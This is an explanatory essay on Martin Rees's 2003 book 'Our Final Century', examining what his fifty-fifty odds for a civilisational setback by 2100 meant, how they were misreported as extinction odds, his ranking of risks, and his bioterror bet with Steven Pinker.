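# Martin Rees's "Our Final Century" (2003): the fifty-fifty estimate and the ranking of risks

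## The book, its argument and its order of risks

*Our Final Century* (2003) is a short book by the British cosmologist Martin Rees about the dangers humanity may face before 2100, above all from its own science. Rees put the odds that "our present civilisation on Earth" will last that long at no better than fifty-fifty. Among the new technologies, he feared biotechnology most, because it could let a few people, or even one, make and spread an engineered pathogen. He also wrote about nuclear war, climate change, asteroids, self-copying machines, particle colliders and superintelligent computers.

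Rees mainly feared a civilisational setback, meaning damage as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war but with humanity surviving. He explained his odds that way in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, and added that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential, so a disaster from which people recover does not count as one. Press reports of the book often confused setback with extinction.

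### Why a cosmologist wrote it

In 2003 Rees was sixty and a Royal Society Research Professor at Cambridge, known for his work on black holes, quasars and the formation of galaxies. He had been Astronomer Royal since 1995, a purely honorary post, as Walker (2003) explains in the BBC profile *Sir Martin Rees*. His earlier books for general readers were about the universe, and King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, called *Our Final Century* his gloomiest by far.

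Rees had been worried long before he wrote the book. In *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014), he recalls joining student vigils and demonstrations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010), he was also active for many years in Pugwash, the peace movement that Joseph Rotblat and Bertrand Russell founded in the 1950s in response to nuclear weapons. Rees told Vision that he had given talks on scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment for many years, and that he turned the notes into the book. He admitted he was no expert in many of the sciences involved, and said he had tried to quote people who were.

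Cosmology gave Rees a further reason to discuss extinction at length, although he thinks it unlikely. The Sun has about six billion years left, so life on Earth may have more future than past. In a June 2004 lecture, *Science in a Complex World*, Rees asked his audience to imagine a walk across America that begins in New York at the Sun's birth and ends in California at its death. Each step takes two thousand years, and all of recorded history is five or six steps somewhere in Kansas, before the halfway point. A catastrophe that ended intelligent life now would cut off the rest of its possible future, and if no other planet has intelligent life, none would remain anywhere.

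Rees called the book *Our Final Century?*, with a question mark. The author's note to his April 2003 newspaper article, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), still included the question mark and gave 1 May as the publication date. Heinemann, the British publisher, dropped the question mark. In the United States, Basic Books changed "Century" to "Hour", because Americans like instant gratification, as Rees joked in the 2004 lecture. Sources differ on the British subtitle. Campbell's review, *Our Final Century* (2003), lists the hardback with *Will the human race survive the twenty-first century?*, while Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003) gives *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Both subtitles refer to the survival of the species, whereas Rees's odds were about civilisation, which probably made it harder for reviewers to distinguish the two.

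### How one person could be enough

The central argument starts from the difference between nuclear and biological weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of money, expertise and plant, which until recently only great powers could muster. Biological weapons need only small-scale equipment, Rees told La Stampa (2005), so small groups or even individuals could make them. Before the book's launch, a diary note in Times Higher Education reported his forecast at a meeting that within 20 to 25 years ordinary individuals would hold power comparable to that of a nuclear-armed state.

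A small fraction of people have always wanted to do harm on a large scale, but they lacked the means. Rees's usual example is someone with the mindset of a computer virus writer. He argues in a memorial lecture for Rotblat, Rees (2006), *Dark Material*, that scientific training is no safeguard, since a trained scientist can also be a fanatic. His argument also covers harm without malice. He pairs bioterror, the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen, with bioerror, his word for an accident that has the same effect. Deterrence may have kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other, but it doesn't work on people who intend no harm and has little effect on people who are ready to die.

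The harm would also spread further than it once did. Modern societies depend on power grids, air travel and just-in-time deliveries, and news of a local attack can frighten the whole world. In the 2014 essay Rees points out that English villages went on functioning when the Black Death halved their populations, whereas a modern society might break down once its hospitals overflowed, even with well under one per cent of its people dead. In *End of the world?*, his review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Robert Park cited the recent blackout of 14 August 2003, when a fairly small disruption in Ohio spread through the electricity grid and cut power to state after state.

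Rees thinks governments could only partly stop the dangerous work by banning it. The same discovery usually has good and bad uses, and nobody can foresee them all. If one country imposes rules alone, researchers and companies move to another. Global rules would be as hard to enforce as drug laws, and even very intrusive surveillance would miss some people. So if a great many people are able to cause a catastrophe, one person's malice or mistake may be enough to bring it about.

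A simple sum shows the force of this. It is an illustration and not Rees's own. Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small probability p of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that a particular person does not is 1 − p, and the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one does is therefore

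P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If there are a million capable people and each has a 1 in 100 million chance a year, P is about 1% a year. Over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100, that compounds to about 62%.

Other writers have since made serious calculations of this kind. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a model with two parameters, one for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and one for its psychology and social conditions. It gave our own civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) starts from the roughly 180,000 people who published five or more articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median lifespan of civilisation would be 3.8 years. If capital is the limiting factor and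 only 2,755 actors have enough of it, the median is 251 years.

That spread suggests that such results are unreliable. In the illustration above, if p is ten times smaller, the risk by 2100 falls from 62% to 9%, and if it is ten times larger, catastrophe is nearly certain. Nobody knows p to within a factor of ten. The formula proves that tiny individual probabilities can add up to a large one, but it does not establish whether they do.

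The calculation also assumes independence, but a published recipe or a war could make many people more dangerous in the same year, and a good vaccine could make all of them less so. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% every year or zero every year. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 drops to about 43%, because the disasters are concentrated in the bad case. The calculation further assumes equal probabilities, but p for malice is practically zero for nearly every biologist. The risk of bioterror therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous people acquire the skill, and the risk of bioerror on how many laboratories work carelessly.

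Rees imagined a "doomsday machine" with millions of independent fingers on the button, but remarked, in both the book and the 2003 article, that such a world is perhaps too unstable ever to come about, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. He expected that long before that point individuals would be able to cause outrages on the scale of the worst terrorism of the day, and that a run of these might make society "corrode and regress". The number of people with a finger on the button may never reach a million because smaller disasters stop the technology from spreading.

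### The order of risks

The book has no numbered list of risks. Tickell describes it as originally a collection of essays, and Park, reviewing it, found that one could read the chapters in any order. Any ranking has to be reconstructed from what Rees wrote and said about each hazard, and the order depends on whether one ranks hazards by how likely they are, how soon they could strike or how bad they would be.

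| Hazard | How likely | How soon | How bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes | Very unlikely in any year; constant | At any time | Regional ruin to global catastrophe |
| Nuclear war | Less likely than in the Cold War; could rise again | A few weapons at any time; a new superpower stand-off later in the century | Up to a billion deaths |
| Environmental damage | Under way and growing | Over decades | Slow, perhaps irreversible |
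| Bioterror and bioerror | Likely enough for Rees to bet on it | Within about twenty years | A million deaths in one event, possibly a civilisational setback |
| Nanomachines, colliders, superintelligence | Very unlikely or unknown | Mostly remote | Extinction or worse |

Natural hazards are the baseline. By Rees's 2014 figures, a body a few kilometres across hits the Earth about once in ten million years, and the yearly risk is the same for us as it was for the Neanderthals. Tickell would have liked more on natural hazards such as new diseases, including AIDS and SARS. He had a point, since the risk from disease is not constant. Rees himself says that air travel can now spread a pandemic within days.

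Rees thinks the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war. Survival does not show that the risk was sensible, just as surviving Russian roulette does not show that it was sensible to play. In the 2004 lecture he said that many people, including Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, put the danger over the Cold War at something like 20%. Rees wrote in 2014 that he would not have chosen even a one-in-six chance of such a war to prevent certain Soviet dominance of Western Europe. He added that the yearly risk of nuclear destruction had been about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids. If the asteroid risk is one in ten million a year, that makes the nuclear risk 0.1% a year, or about 4% over forty years, far below 20%. Perhaps he was counting smaller and more frequent impacts. Either way, these estimates put the risk of nuclear war far above any natural risk.

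The end of the Cold War reduced the danger of nuclear war without removing it, because new superpowers could face each other later in the century and handle a crisis less well. It is not entirely clear how far below biotechnology Rees ranked this danger. When La Stampa asked what scared him most, he began with nuclear weapons. In the Rotblat lecture he said one would have to be an optimist to put the probability much below 50%, though it is unclear whether he meant the probability of a new stand-off or of one that ends in war.

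Unlike the other hazards, environmental damage has already begun. By this Rees means global warming and the loss of species, which worsen as the population grows and each person demands more. He regards the threat as slow. In 2014 he granted that there was little risk of climate catastrophe before 2050, but argued that people who care about the next century should act anyway.

Biotechnology comes first among the new threats because it scores high on both likelihood and nearness. *Smile!*, New York Press' review of the American edition, reports that Rees saw it as by far the most urgent and intractable of current threats, and he bet $1,000 that a single instance of bioterror or bioerror would kill a million people by 2020. Rees also offers the "rather dubious comfort", as Campbell calls it, that if the near-term fears come true, technology will never get far enough for anyone to need to worry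 about supercomputers or nanomachines.

Those remote hazards rank first only on the third measure. They include grey goo, an imagined disaster in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world to copy themselves, and superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans in all intellectual work. Two more involve particle colliders. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of strange quark matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Rees calls choices of this kind, in which a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss, Pascalian wagers. He also discusses the doomsday argument, according to which our place in the order of human births makes an early end of humanity more probable than we thought.

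Chapter lengths offer a rough check on Rees's ranking of risks. In the American edition, *Our final hour* (2003), the chapters on terror and error (pp. 41–60) and extreme risks (pp. 115–134) are twenty pages each, the chapter on human threats to the Earth (pp. 99–114) is sixteen, and the chapter on natural hazards (pp. 89–98) is ten. Natural hazards get the least space, as one would expect, but extreme risks get as much as terror and error, so Rees did not allocate space by probability.

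### What Rees would do about it

Most of Rees's remedies aim to reduce the number of people who want to do harm or to make it harder for them to act. He urges narrowing the gap between rich and poor, in the hope that fewer people will be embittered, and is willing to consider far more intrusive surveillance despite the loss of privacy. He wants scientists to explain the risks openly and the public to share in the decisions, and he is uneasy about secret military research.

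Rees accepts limits on some research, especially on experiments that could release a dangerous pathogen or create conditions that have never occurred in nature. But he rejects the proposal of Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, to give up dangerous lines of science, because no one can separate them from the useful ones in advance. In 1975 molecular biologists voluntarily held back from some gene-splicing experiments. Rees admires their restraint but doubts that scientists could repeat it now that the research community is much larger and more commercial.

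Rees said in 2004 that space offers no solution to the Earth's problems, because we cannot all emigrate. Universe Today's *Book Review* therefore overstated his view when it took human spaceflight to be the only hope he sees. A self-supporting settlement would guard against extinction, but it would not prevent a civilisational setback on Earth, which is the outcome he thought likely.

Several reviewers found Rees's remedies thin. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, had expected serious thoughts about solutions after such a compelling account of the problem, and complained that Rees gave little cause for hope beyond less inequality and more surveillance. The complaint is fair, but Rees's argument makes it hard to answer, because if one person can cause a catastrophe, a remedy that stops nearly everyone may still fail. Partial remedies could still reduce the risk substantially.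 In the illustrative calculation, making each person ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe would cut the risk by 2100 from 62% to 9%.

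## What the fifty-fifty estimate says and how well it is supported

Rees gives the estimate in a single sentence, where he rates the chances of "our present civilisation on Earth" lasting to the end of the century as "no better than fifty-fifty". Strictly, this puts the risk that it will not last at 50% or more.

Rees has explained the sentence in much the same way ever since. In June 2003 he told Braiker in a Newsweek interview that the risk of a severe setback to civilisation was probably 50%, and added, "We won't be wiped out." In 2014 he wrote that he hadn't expected humanity to wipe itself out, but had thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. In 2018 he told the science magazine Undark, in *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, that the end of the species was "most unlikely".

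These remarks make clear what the odds are about, but not how large the setback would have to be. In the interview with Vision, Rees compared it to a catastrophic nuclear war but gave no death toll or recovery time. Anyone judging in 2100 whether it had happened would need both. The word "present" is also a problem, because a civilisation can end by changing into a different one. Tickell notes that about thirty urban societies have arisen since the last ice age and that only ours remains, but many of the others passed on their crops, writing and laws to successors. Rees thinks drugs, implants and genetic changes may alter human character this century, which might end our present civilisation without any setback of the kind he fears.

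### How the odds became odds of extinction

Many accounts of the book applied the fifty-fifty estimate to humanity rather than civilisation. King's review in The Spectator gave it as the odds for humankind, and the Hay Festival advertised Rees's 2003 talk with a fifty-fifty chance for "our species". The Portobello Bookshop still lists the 2004 paperback under the subtitle about humanity's survival. Newsweek's introduction to the Braiker interview warned that humankind might not survive the next hundred years, although Rees said the opposite in the interview itself. ARTelevision (2003) copied that introduction onto a web forum in *Welcome to the World's Final Century!*.

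Later accounts often presented Rees's estimate as the odds of human extinction or survival. The Economist wrote in 2019 that he had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50%. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees helped to found at Cambridge, reproduced the passage without correction in *Will humans wipe out humanity?* (2019). A podcast summary on CSER's site also gives humans a 50% chance of surviving past 2100. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, repeated the extinction figure during the coronavirus pandemic. *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026) quotes Rees's sentence correctly, but under a headline about humanity's odds.

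Specialists have made the same mistake. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a survey of how researchers put numbers on such risks, lists Rees's figure as an estimate of the overall probability of human extinction.

Rees's wording made this reading easy. He attached the 50% to the lesser disaster, but he also wrote about extinction, and a reader who meets the two close together will easily join them. SCMP's *Scientists*, a column in the South China Morning Post, quotes the odds together with a warning from the book that technology could jeopardise life's potential, "foreclosing its human and post-human future". Elsewhere in the book, Rees compares us with the first sea creatures to crawl onto dry land and writes that if something had "clobbered" them, the evolution of land animals would have been in jeopardy. In his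 newspaper article of April 2003, he wrote that one person's error "could do us all in".

### Where the number comes from

Rees did not calculate the odds, although *Doom and Gloom by 2100* (Wakefield, 2004), a profile in Scientific American, describes him as "calculating" them. When Hulme, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, asked him in 2017 for the basis of the calculation, Rees answered that "we can't really calculate it". *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives the usual reason: the worst catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past events to count.

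Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, correctly states what the odds refer to, but writes that Rees reached them after surveying all the ways humanity could destroy itself. The book goes through the hazards one by one, so this is a natural guess, but it doesn't fit Rees's statement to Braiker that he would make the same sort of assessment "even if we just considered the nuclear threat".

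If nuclear war alone carried a 50% risk by 2100, and all the other hazards together carried an independent 30% risk, the chance of escaping both would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, and the total risk would be 65%. The total would stay at 50% only if the other hazards added nothing, but Rees wrote the book largely to warn about them. Either the 50% is a minimum, which "no better than" permits, or he was roughly judging the century as a whole without adding up the separate risks. The second seems more likely, given how loosely he speaks of "that sort of assessment".

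Nuclear war could just about support the figure without help. Rees has cited 20% as a common estimate of the danger over the Cold War, and he spoke to Braiker of "the 30 years of the cold war". If each thirty-year period has an 80% chance of passing safely, the chance of getting through the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 is

0.8^(97/30) ≈ 0.49

The risk is then 51%, very close to Rees's figure. This may be coincidence, since he never published such a calculation, and spreading the 20% over forty years gives 42%. Both results also assume that every year until 2100 is as dangerous as the Cold War, whereas Rees told Vision that the risk of a massive exchange had diminished for the time being. He does quote a more alarming estimate from President Kennedy, who, according to Rees, put the odds of disaster at one stage of the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. Two such crises, each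 with a one-in-three chance of war, would give a 56% chance overall, but Kennedy's estimate was also a guess.

Reuters reported in June 2003 that Rees put the risk a hundred years earlier at 20%. He conceded to Braiker that nobody in 1903 could have foreseen nuclear weapons, so this must be a judgement in hindsight, and it matches the Cold War figure. A 20% risk over a century is about 0.22% a year, and a 50% risk over 97 years is about 0.71% a year. If Reuters reported him correctly, Rees thinks an average year in this century is about three times as dangerous as one in the last.

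Rees told Vision that his 50-50 odds showed he was "very open-minded" about how the century would go, which suggests a quite different basis for the estimate. If fifty-fifty only means that he can't tell, it deserves little weight, because the number depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who considers a setback and no setback equally likely gets 50%, but someone who considers a nuclear setback, a biological one and none at all equally likely gets 67%. Rees plainly means more than this, since he also told Vision that one would have to be an optimist to call such a disaster unlikely. By 2017, though, the causes he listed for Hulme were the pressure of nine or ten billion people and, more likely, the misuse of technology by small groups. He left out war between great powers, which in 2003 had been enough to justify the figure by itself.

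### The doomsday argument

Rees gives a chapter to the doomsday argument, which reaches a gloomy conclusion without examining any particular hazard. It treats each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. The cosmologist Brandon Carter framed the argument in 1983, according to *20 Ways the World Could End* (Powell, 2000). The philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist Richard Gott developed versions of it.

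Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Take two possibilities: humanity ends early, after 200 billion births, or late, after 200 trillion. Suppose that the evidence about actual hazards leads you to give the early end a probability of 1%. Now consider your own place in the order, somewhere near the 100 billionth. If you are equally likely to occupy any place, the chance of having that one is 1 in 200 billion if the end is early and 1 in 200 trillion if it is late. The early end makes your position a thousand times more probable, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

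P(early) = (0.01 × 1000) / (0.01 × 1000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91

Your birth rank alone has raised the probability of an early end from 1% to 91%.

The main objection, which the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks raised in 1992, is that the calculation ignores the evidence that you exist at all. If the end is late, a thousand times as many people live, so your existence favours a late end by a factor of a thousand. That exactly cancels the shift and brings the probability back to 1%. Defenders of the argument object that the same reasoning would let a philosopher, without any astronomical observations, favour any theory that fills the universe with people. Philosophers still disagree about which side has the worse problem. Who counts as a person is also unclear. Campbell mentions that humanity might be transformed into something different, in which case the last human birth need not be a disaster.

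Rees does not rest his estimate on any of this. Campbell reports that Rees seems not entirely convinced by the argument, though Rees admits that its flaw is hard to state. The argument also couldn't yield his figure. At about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take more than 700 years, so even the early end in the example falls long after 2100. About 12.6 billion births fit between 2003 and 2100, which is 11% of all births up to that date. If humanity ended then, we would be among the last 11% of people ever born, and a person picked at random has only an 11% chance of being in that group. Published versions of the argument vary widely. Beard and colleagues found one that gives less than a 2.5% chance of humanity failing to last another 5,100 years, and another that gives a 20% chance of its not surviving the next century. All of them concern the end of the species,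 while Rees's setback would leave plenty of people still to be born.

### What the reviewers objected to

Turney called the figure "pretty much guesswork" because most of the dangers combine a very small chance with a very bad result. He didn't find this reassuring. In Rees's defence, a calculation might not have been much better. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the pandemic risk from the same kind of influenza research, which differed by more than seven orders of magnitude even though both used the same simple model. Rees was also not unusual. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that none of the high estimates of extinction risk they knew of came from a rigorous method, and 45% of the sources in the later survey relied at least partly on somebody's opinion.

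Still, Rees could have shown more of his reasoning. Beard and colleagues class his figure as an opinion without clear reasoning, and that criticism holds even though they mistook what the figure refers to. They recommend dividing the danger into separate threats and estimating the probability of each. If Rees had done that, a reader who accepted his view of nuclear war but doubted his view of biotechnology could have worked out a different total. Because he gave only the overall figure, readers can only accept or reject the 50% as a whole.

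Tickell had more faith than Rees in "human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognise the problems. Beard and colleagues lend him some support. Most estimates assume that people will go on reducing risks about as hard as they do now, and Beard and colleagues suspect that this usually overstates the danger because it leaves out new technical defences and better government. They also allow that economic growth can make the world more fragile. Tickell's case is weakest where it depends on people recognising the problems in time. On environmental damage, he grants that "a catastrophe or two" may have to happen before anyone takes radical action. Learning that way might work for slow damage, but it doesn't help against an engineered pathogen if the first catastrophe is already the setback.

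Tickell also expected readers to remember earlier prophecies of doom that came to nothing. Rees conceded in 2014 that the environmental warnings of the 1970s had been far from accurate, but argued that the hazards may only have been postponed. Anyone could defend a failed forecast that way, though Rees's own forecast does specify a date. In the Vision interview, he replied to those who thought him too pessimistic that they were in denial about the growing power of individuals and small groups. That may be true of some of them, but it gives no reason to prefer 50% to 20%.

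The programmer John Walker was ruder in a short notice on his website, Fourmilab (2003). He complained that Rees labels people according to whether he approves of them, reducing the physicist Freeman Dyson to a "futurist". He also caught an endnote that understates the number of protons and neutrons in a human body by 56 orders of magnitude, probably because of a stray minus sign in the exponent, since the true number is around 10^28. Neither the labels nor the endnote error affects the fifty-fifty estimate.

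### What the first twenty-three years can test

No setback on the scale Rees described has happened since 2003. The coronavirus pandemic killed many millions of people, but civilisation kept functioning. The absence of such a setback is only slight evidence against his estimate.

If the yearly risk is constant and adds up to 50% over 97 years, then each year has a 0.71% chance of bringing the setback. The chance of 23 quiet years is

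0.5^(23/97) ≈ 0.85

So even if Rees was right, the world had an 85% chance of reaching 2026 without a setback. Imagine someone who in 2003 thought it equally likely that Rees had the rate right and that there was no risk at all. The quiet years were certain if there was no risk, and 85% likely if Rees was right. The probability that he was right therefore falls from 50% to

0.85 / (0.85 + 1) ≈ 0.46

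If nothing happens until 2100, it will still be 33%. If the danger instead grows steadily from zero in 2003, as it might if it depends on the spread of technology, the chance of 23 quiet years rises to 96%, and the same person should now be at 49%. Rees's bet on a million casualties by 2020 is a stronger test because its deadline was much nearer.

Beard and colleagues point out that nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so humanity's survival so far is poor evidence about the risk of extinction. This hardly affects Rees's odds, since people would still be around to remember a setback. A better test would also count near misses, as the risk modeller Gordon Woo recommends for rare disasters, but someone would first have to judge how close each one came.

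Rees has not lowered his estimate. In about 2012 he told io9 that the odds were "about the same", and in 2017 he told Hulme that the risk of a very severe setback by the end of the century was at least 50%. Because the end date is fixed, repeating the figure implies a higher yearly risk. If the yearly risk had stayed constant since 2003, the risk remaining in 2017 would have been about 45%. A 50% risk over the remaining 83 years requires a yearly risk about a sixth higher than he implied in 2003. He may well believe the yearly risk has risen, since he told io9 that the threats were growing, but he hasn't presented this as a change of mind.

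### Later estimates

Other people have since estimated probabilities for this century, mostly of different events. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six in his 2020 book, which expanding.mind's *The Precipice* summarises. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated the risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Yetman reports a 2026 estimate of the chance of extinction through artificial intelligence by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

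| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, or worse | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction, unrecoverable collapse or lasting dystopia | This century | About 17% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity within five years | To 2100 | Superforecasters 9%, specialists 20% (medians) |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | Superforecasters 1%, specialists 6% (medians) |
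| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | More than 10% |

Ord's one in six is compatible with Rees's one in two, though it looks far more hopeful. An existential catastrophe would also end our present civilisation, so Rees's estimate could include Ord's. A third of Rees's disasters would then be permanent. Ord may be more pessimistic than Rees about the worst outcomes, since Rees calls extinction most unlikely.

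The tournament's question about the death of a tenth of humanity comes closest to what Rees had in mind. His constant rate, applied from 2022, gives 43%, about twice the specialists' figure and nearly five times the superforecasters'. The difference in definition may explain part of the gap, since a collapse of trade and government could set civilisation back badly while killing fewer than one person in ten, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

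Hubinger's estimate is for the worst outcome, from a single cause, within ten years. If the risk is constant over the century, Rees's fifty-fifty estimate implies a 7% chance of a setback of any kind in the same period.

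## Engineered pathogens, laboratory error and the bet on a million casualties

Rees put biology first among the new threats partly because dangerous biological work looks so much like useful work. The same small-scale equipment can be used for medicine or for harm, so an inspector learns very little from finding it. Turney thought engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other threats in the book.

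The skills are spreading too. Rees (2021) points out in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, that the first draft of the human genome took an international project with a $3 billion budget, but twenty years later sequencing one person's genome cost less than $1,000. Scientists have also learned to build genes and simple genomes from scratch, and amateurs have taken up biology as a hobby. The fall in price shows how fast the field is moving, but reading a genome is much easier than making a dangerous one, so it doesn't show how many people could do harm.

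Rees argued in Times Higher Education that an attack would need only a fanatic, not an organised terror network. One of the book's examples, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, partly supports this because it shows that some people have both the education and the wish to kill strangers. The sect's members included trained scientists, and it killed about a dozen people by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. But Aum also tried biological agents and killed nobody with them. If a rich organisation with its own laboratories failed, a lone amateur of the time would probably have failed too.

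The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are closer to what Rees feared. The FBI attributed them to a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked alone but had the training and equipment of a government programme.

Bioerror can happen without anyone intending harm. An accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant killed at least 66 people in 1979, and in 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey and infected British livestock. Rees and Pinker also describe experiments in 2011 in which Dutch and American groups made a bird flu virus more dangerous to prepare for natural mutations. Critics feared that such a virus might escape or that terrorists might release it. The American government stopped funding such work in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017.

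### From a million deaths to a million casualties

Rees made his $1,000 bet in 2002, in a series of "long bets" in Wired magazine, as New York Press notes. The book describes it as a bet on a million deaths, but the wording on Long Bets, a website where people back public predictions with money for charity, requires "one million casualties in a single event" within six months.

The bet on Long Bets counted casualties, while the prediction in the book counted deaths. Under the bet's detailed terms, casualties ideally included people who needed hospital treatment, but not people who died only indirectly. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people and put another 900,000 in hospital would therefore win Rees the bet without fulfilling the book's prediction. The bet's deadline was also looser, because the six months in which the casualties had to occur only had to begin by the end of 2020. But an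 epidemic that took three years to reach a million deaths could fulfil the book's prediction and still not meet the terms of the bet.

The difference between deaths and casualties is easy to miss. In April 2020, Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* compared the 211,533 deaths from Covid-19 up to then with the million casualties in the bet, a comparison that left out everyone in hospital.

| Version | What had to happen for Rees to win | Deadline |
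|---|---|---|
| The book, 2003 | One instance of bioerror or bioterror kills a million people | 2020 |
| Long Bets | Bioterror or bioerror causes a million casualties in a single event within six months | The six months begin by 31 December 2020 |
| Agreement of 2022 | Two of 11 public health agencies call a laboratory origin of Covid-19 more likely than not | End of 2024 |

A reviewer of one of Rees's later books wrote in the New Statesman that Rees had "calculated a 50 per cent chance" of such an incident by 2020. This is wrong. Rees gave 50% as his odds for civilisation, and he made the biological forecast without attaching a probability.

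The bet is only weak evidence of how confident Rees was. Long Bets accepts only even odds, so someone who cared only about winning would back a prediction only if it seemed more likely than not. But as Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the winnings go to charity, so nobody can make money by betting there. Rees says he fervently hoped to lose. He may simply have wanted to draw attention to the danger, although he also found that some better-informed colleagues thought a catastrophe more likely than he did.

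### Pinker's reasons and Rees's replies

Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 at stake. He had written two books on the historical decline of violence, poverty and disease, and he thought Rees's forecast was typical of the habits of mind that make people too gloomy. People judge a disaster probable if they can picture it easily. They also treat pessimists as serious and responsible, and optimists as naive, so forecasters have a reason to predict the worst. Pinker's example of a false alarm was the "Y2K bug", the computer fault that was supposed to bring down civilisation at the end of 1999.

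These points explain why people might believe in a nonexistent danger, but they can't show that this danger doesn't exist. Pinker argued more directly from past cases that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened. A religious sect in Oregon had made 751 people ill and killed nobody, the anthrax letters had killed five, and the Soviet leak had killed 66. A million casualties would be more than a thousand times worse than any of these. The argument's weakness is that most of this record comes from a time when far fewer people could alter a pathogen, and Rees's forecast depended on that number rising.

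Pinker also thought very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of them have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Suppose 10,000 people would gladly kill a million strangers, and one in 10,000 of them has the skill. That leaves one person, who must still avoid mishaps, informers and the police. Rees could accept the first number and dispute the second, since the fraction with the skill rises as biology gets easier. If it rises to one in a hundred, there are a hundred such people. The calculation also leaves out bioerror, since a careless researcher can cause a disaster without wanting to.

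Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the harm, just as one crash can wipe out years of gains in the financial markets. If a hazard killed 1,000 people in each of 99 years and ten million in the hundredth, that last year would account for 99% of the deaths. Yet if each year had a 1% chance of being the bad one, someone who watched for twenty years would have an 82% chance of never seeing it. Pinker accepted that wars and pandemics follow this pattern, but noted that complex plots usually fail. Rees answered that one success is too many if the damage spreads worldwide.

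Rees's reply was about how much a catastrophe would matter. That is a good reason to prepare for one, but not to expect one by 2020, which was the subject of the bet. A person could consistently take Pinker's side of the bet and spend money on the precautions Rees wanted.

### Why Covid-19 did not settle the bet

Covid-19 passed the threshold. Ridley (2024), in *Wuhan wager*, counted at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so the second half of the year alone would have met even the stricter requirement of a million deaths. But Rees had excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have taken the bet otherwise. The result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. The two men quickly agreed that a laboratory origin would mean Rees had won.

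When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed at once, by email, to wait for clearer evidence. By June they thought they had been right to wait, because more scientists had begun to take a laboratory leak seriously, although most still considered an animal origin more probable. They also admitted that the bet might never be settled.

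In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a substitute bet. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) explains that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, and that theirs had become too vague to settle. They adopted a question from the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). Rees would win if at least two agencies from a list of 11 stated by the end of 2024 that Covid-19 had more likely than not begun in a laboratory.

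Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, went through the list of agencies shortly before the deadline and expected Pinker to win. The American Centers for Disease Control had taken no position, and neither had its equivalents in Europe, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong. Public Health England no longer existed. Ridley saw no chance that China's agency would blame a Chinese laboratory, or that the World Health Organization (WHO) would contradict China.

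Pinker won. Metaculus closed the question on 1 January 2025 with the answer No, which its forecasters had thought 99% likely. Yet by then both men leaned towards a lab leak. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin", and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. In his letter Pinker accepted that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question. Rees had told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between America and China.

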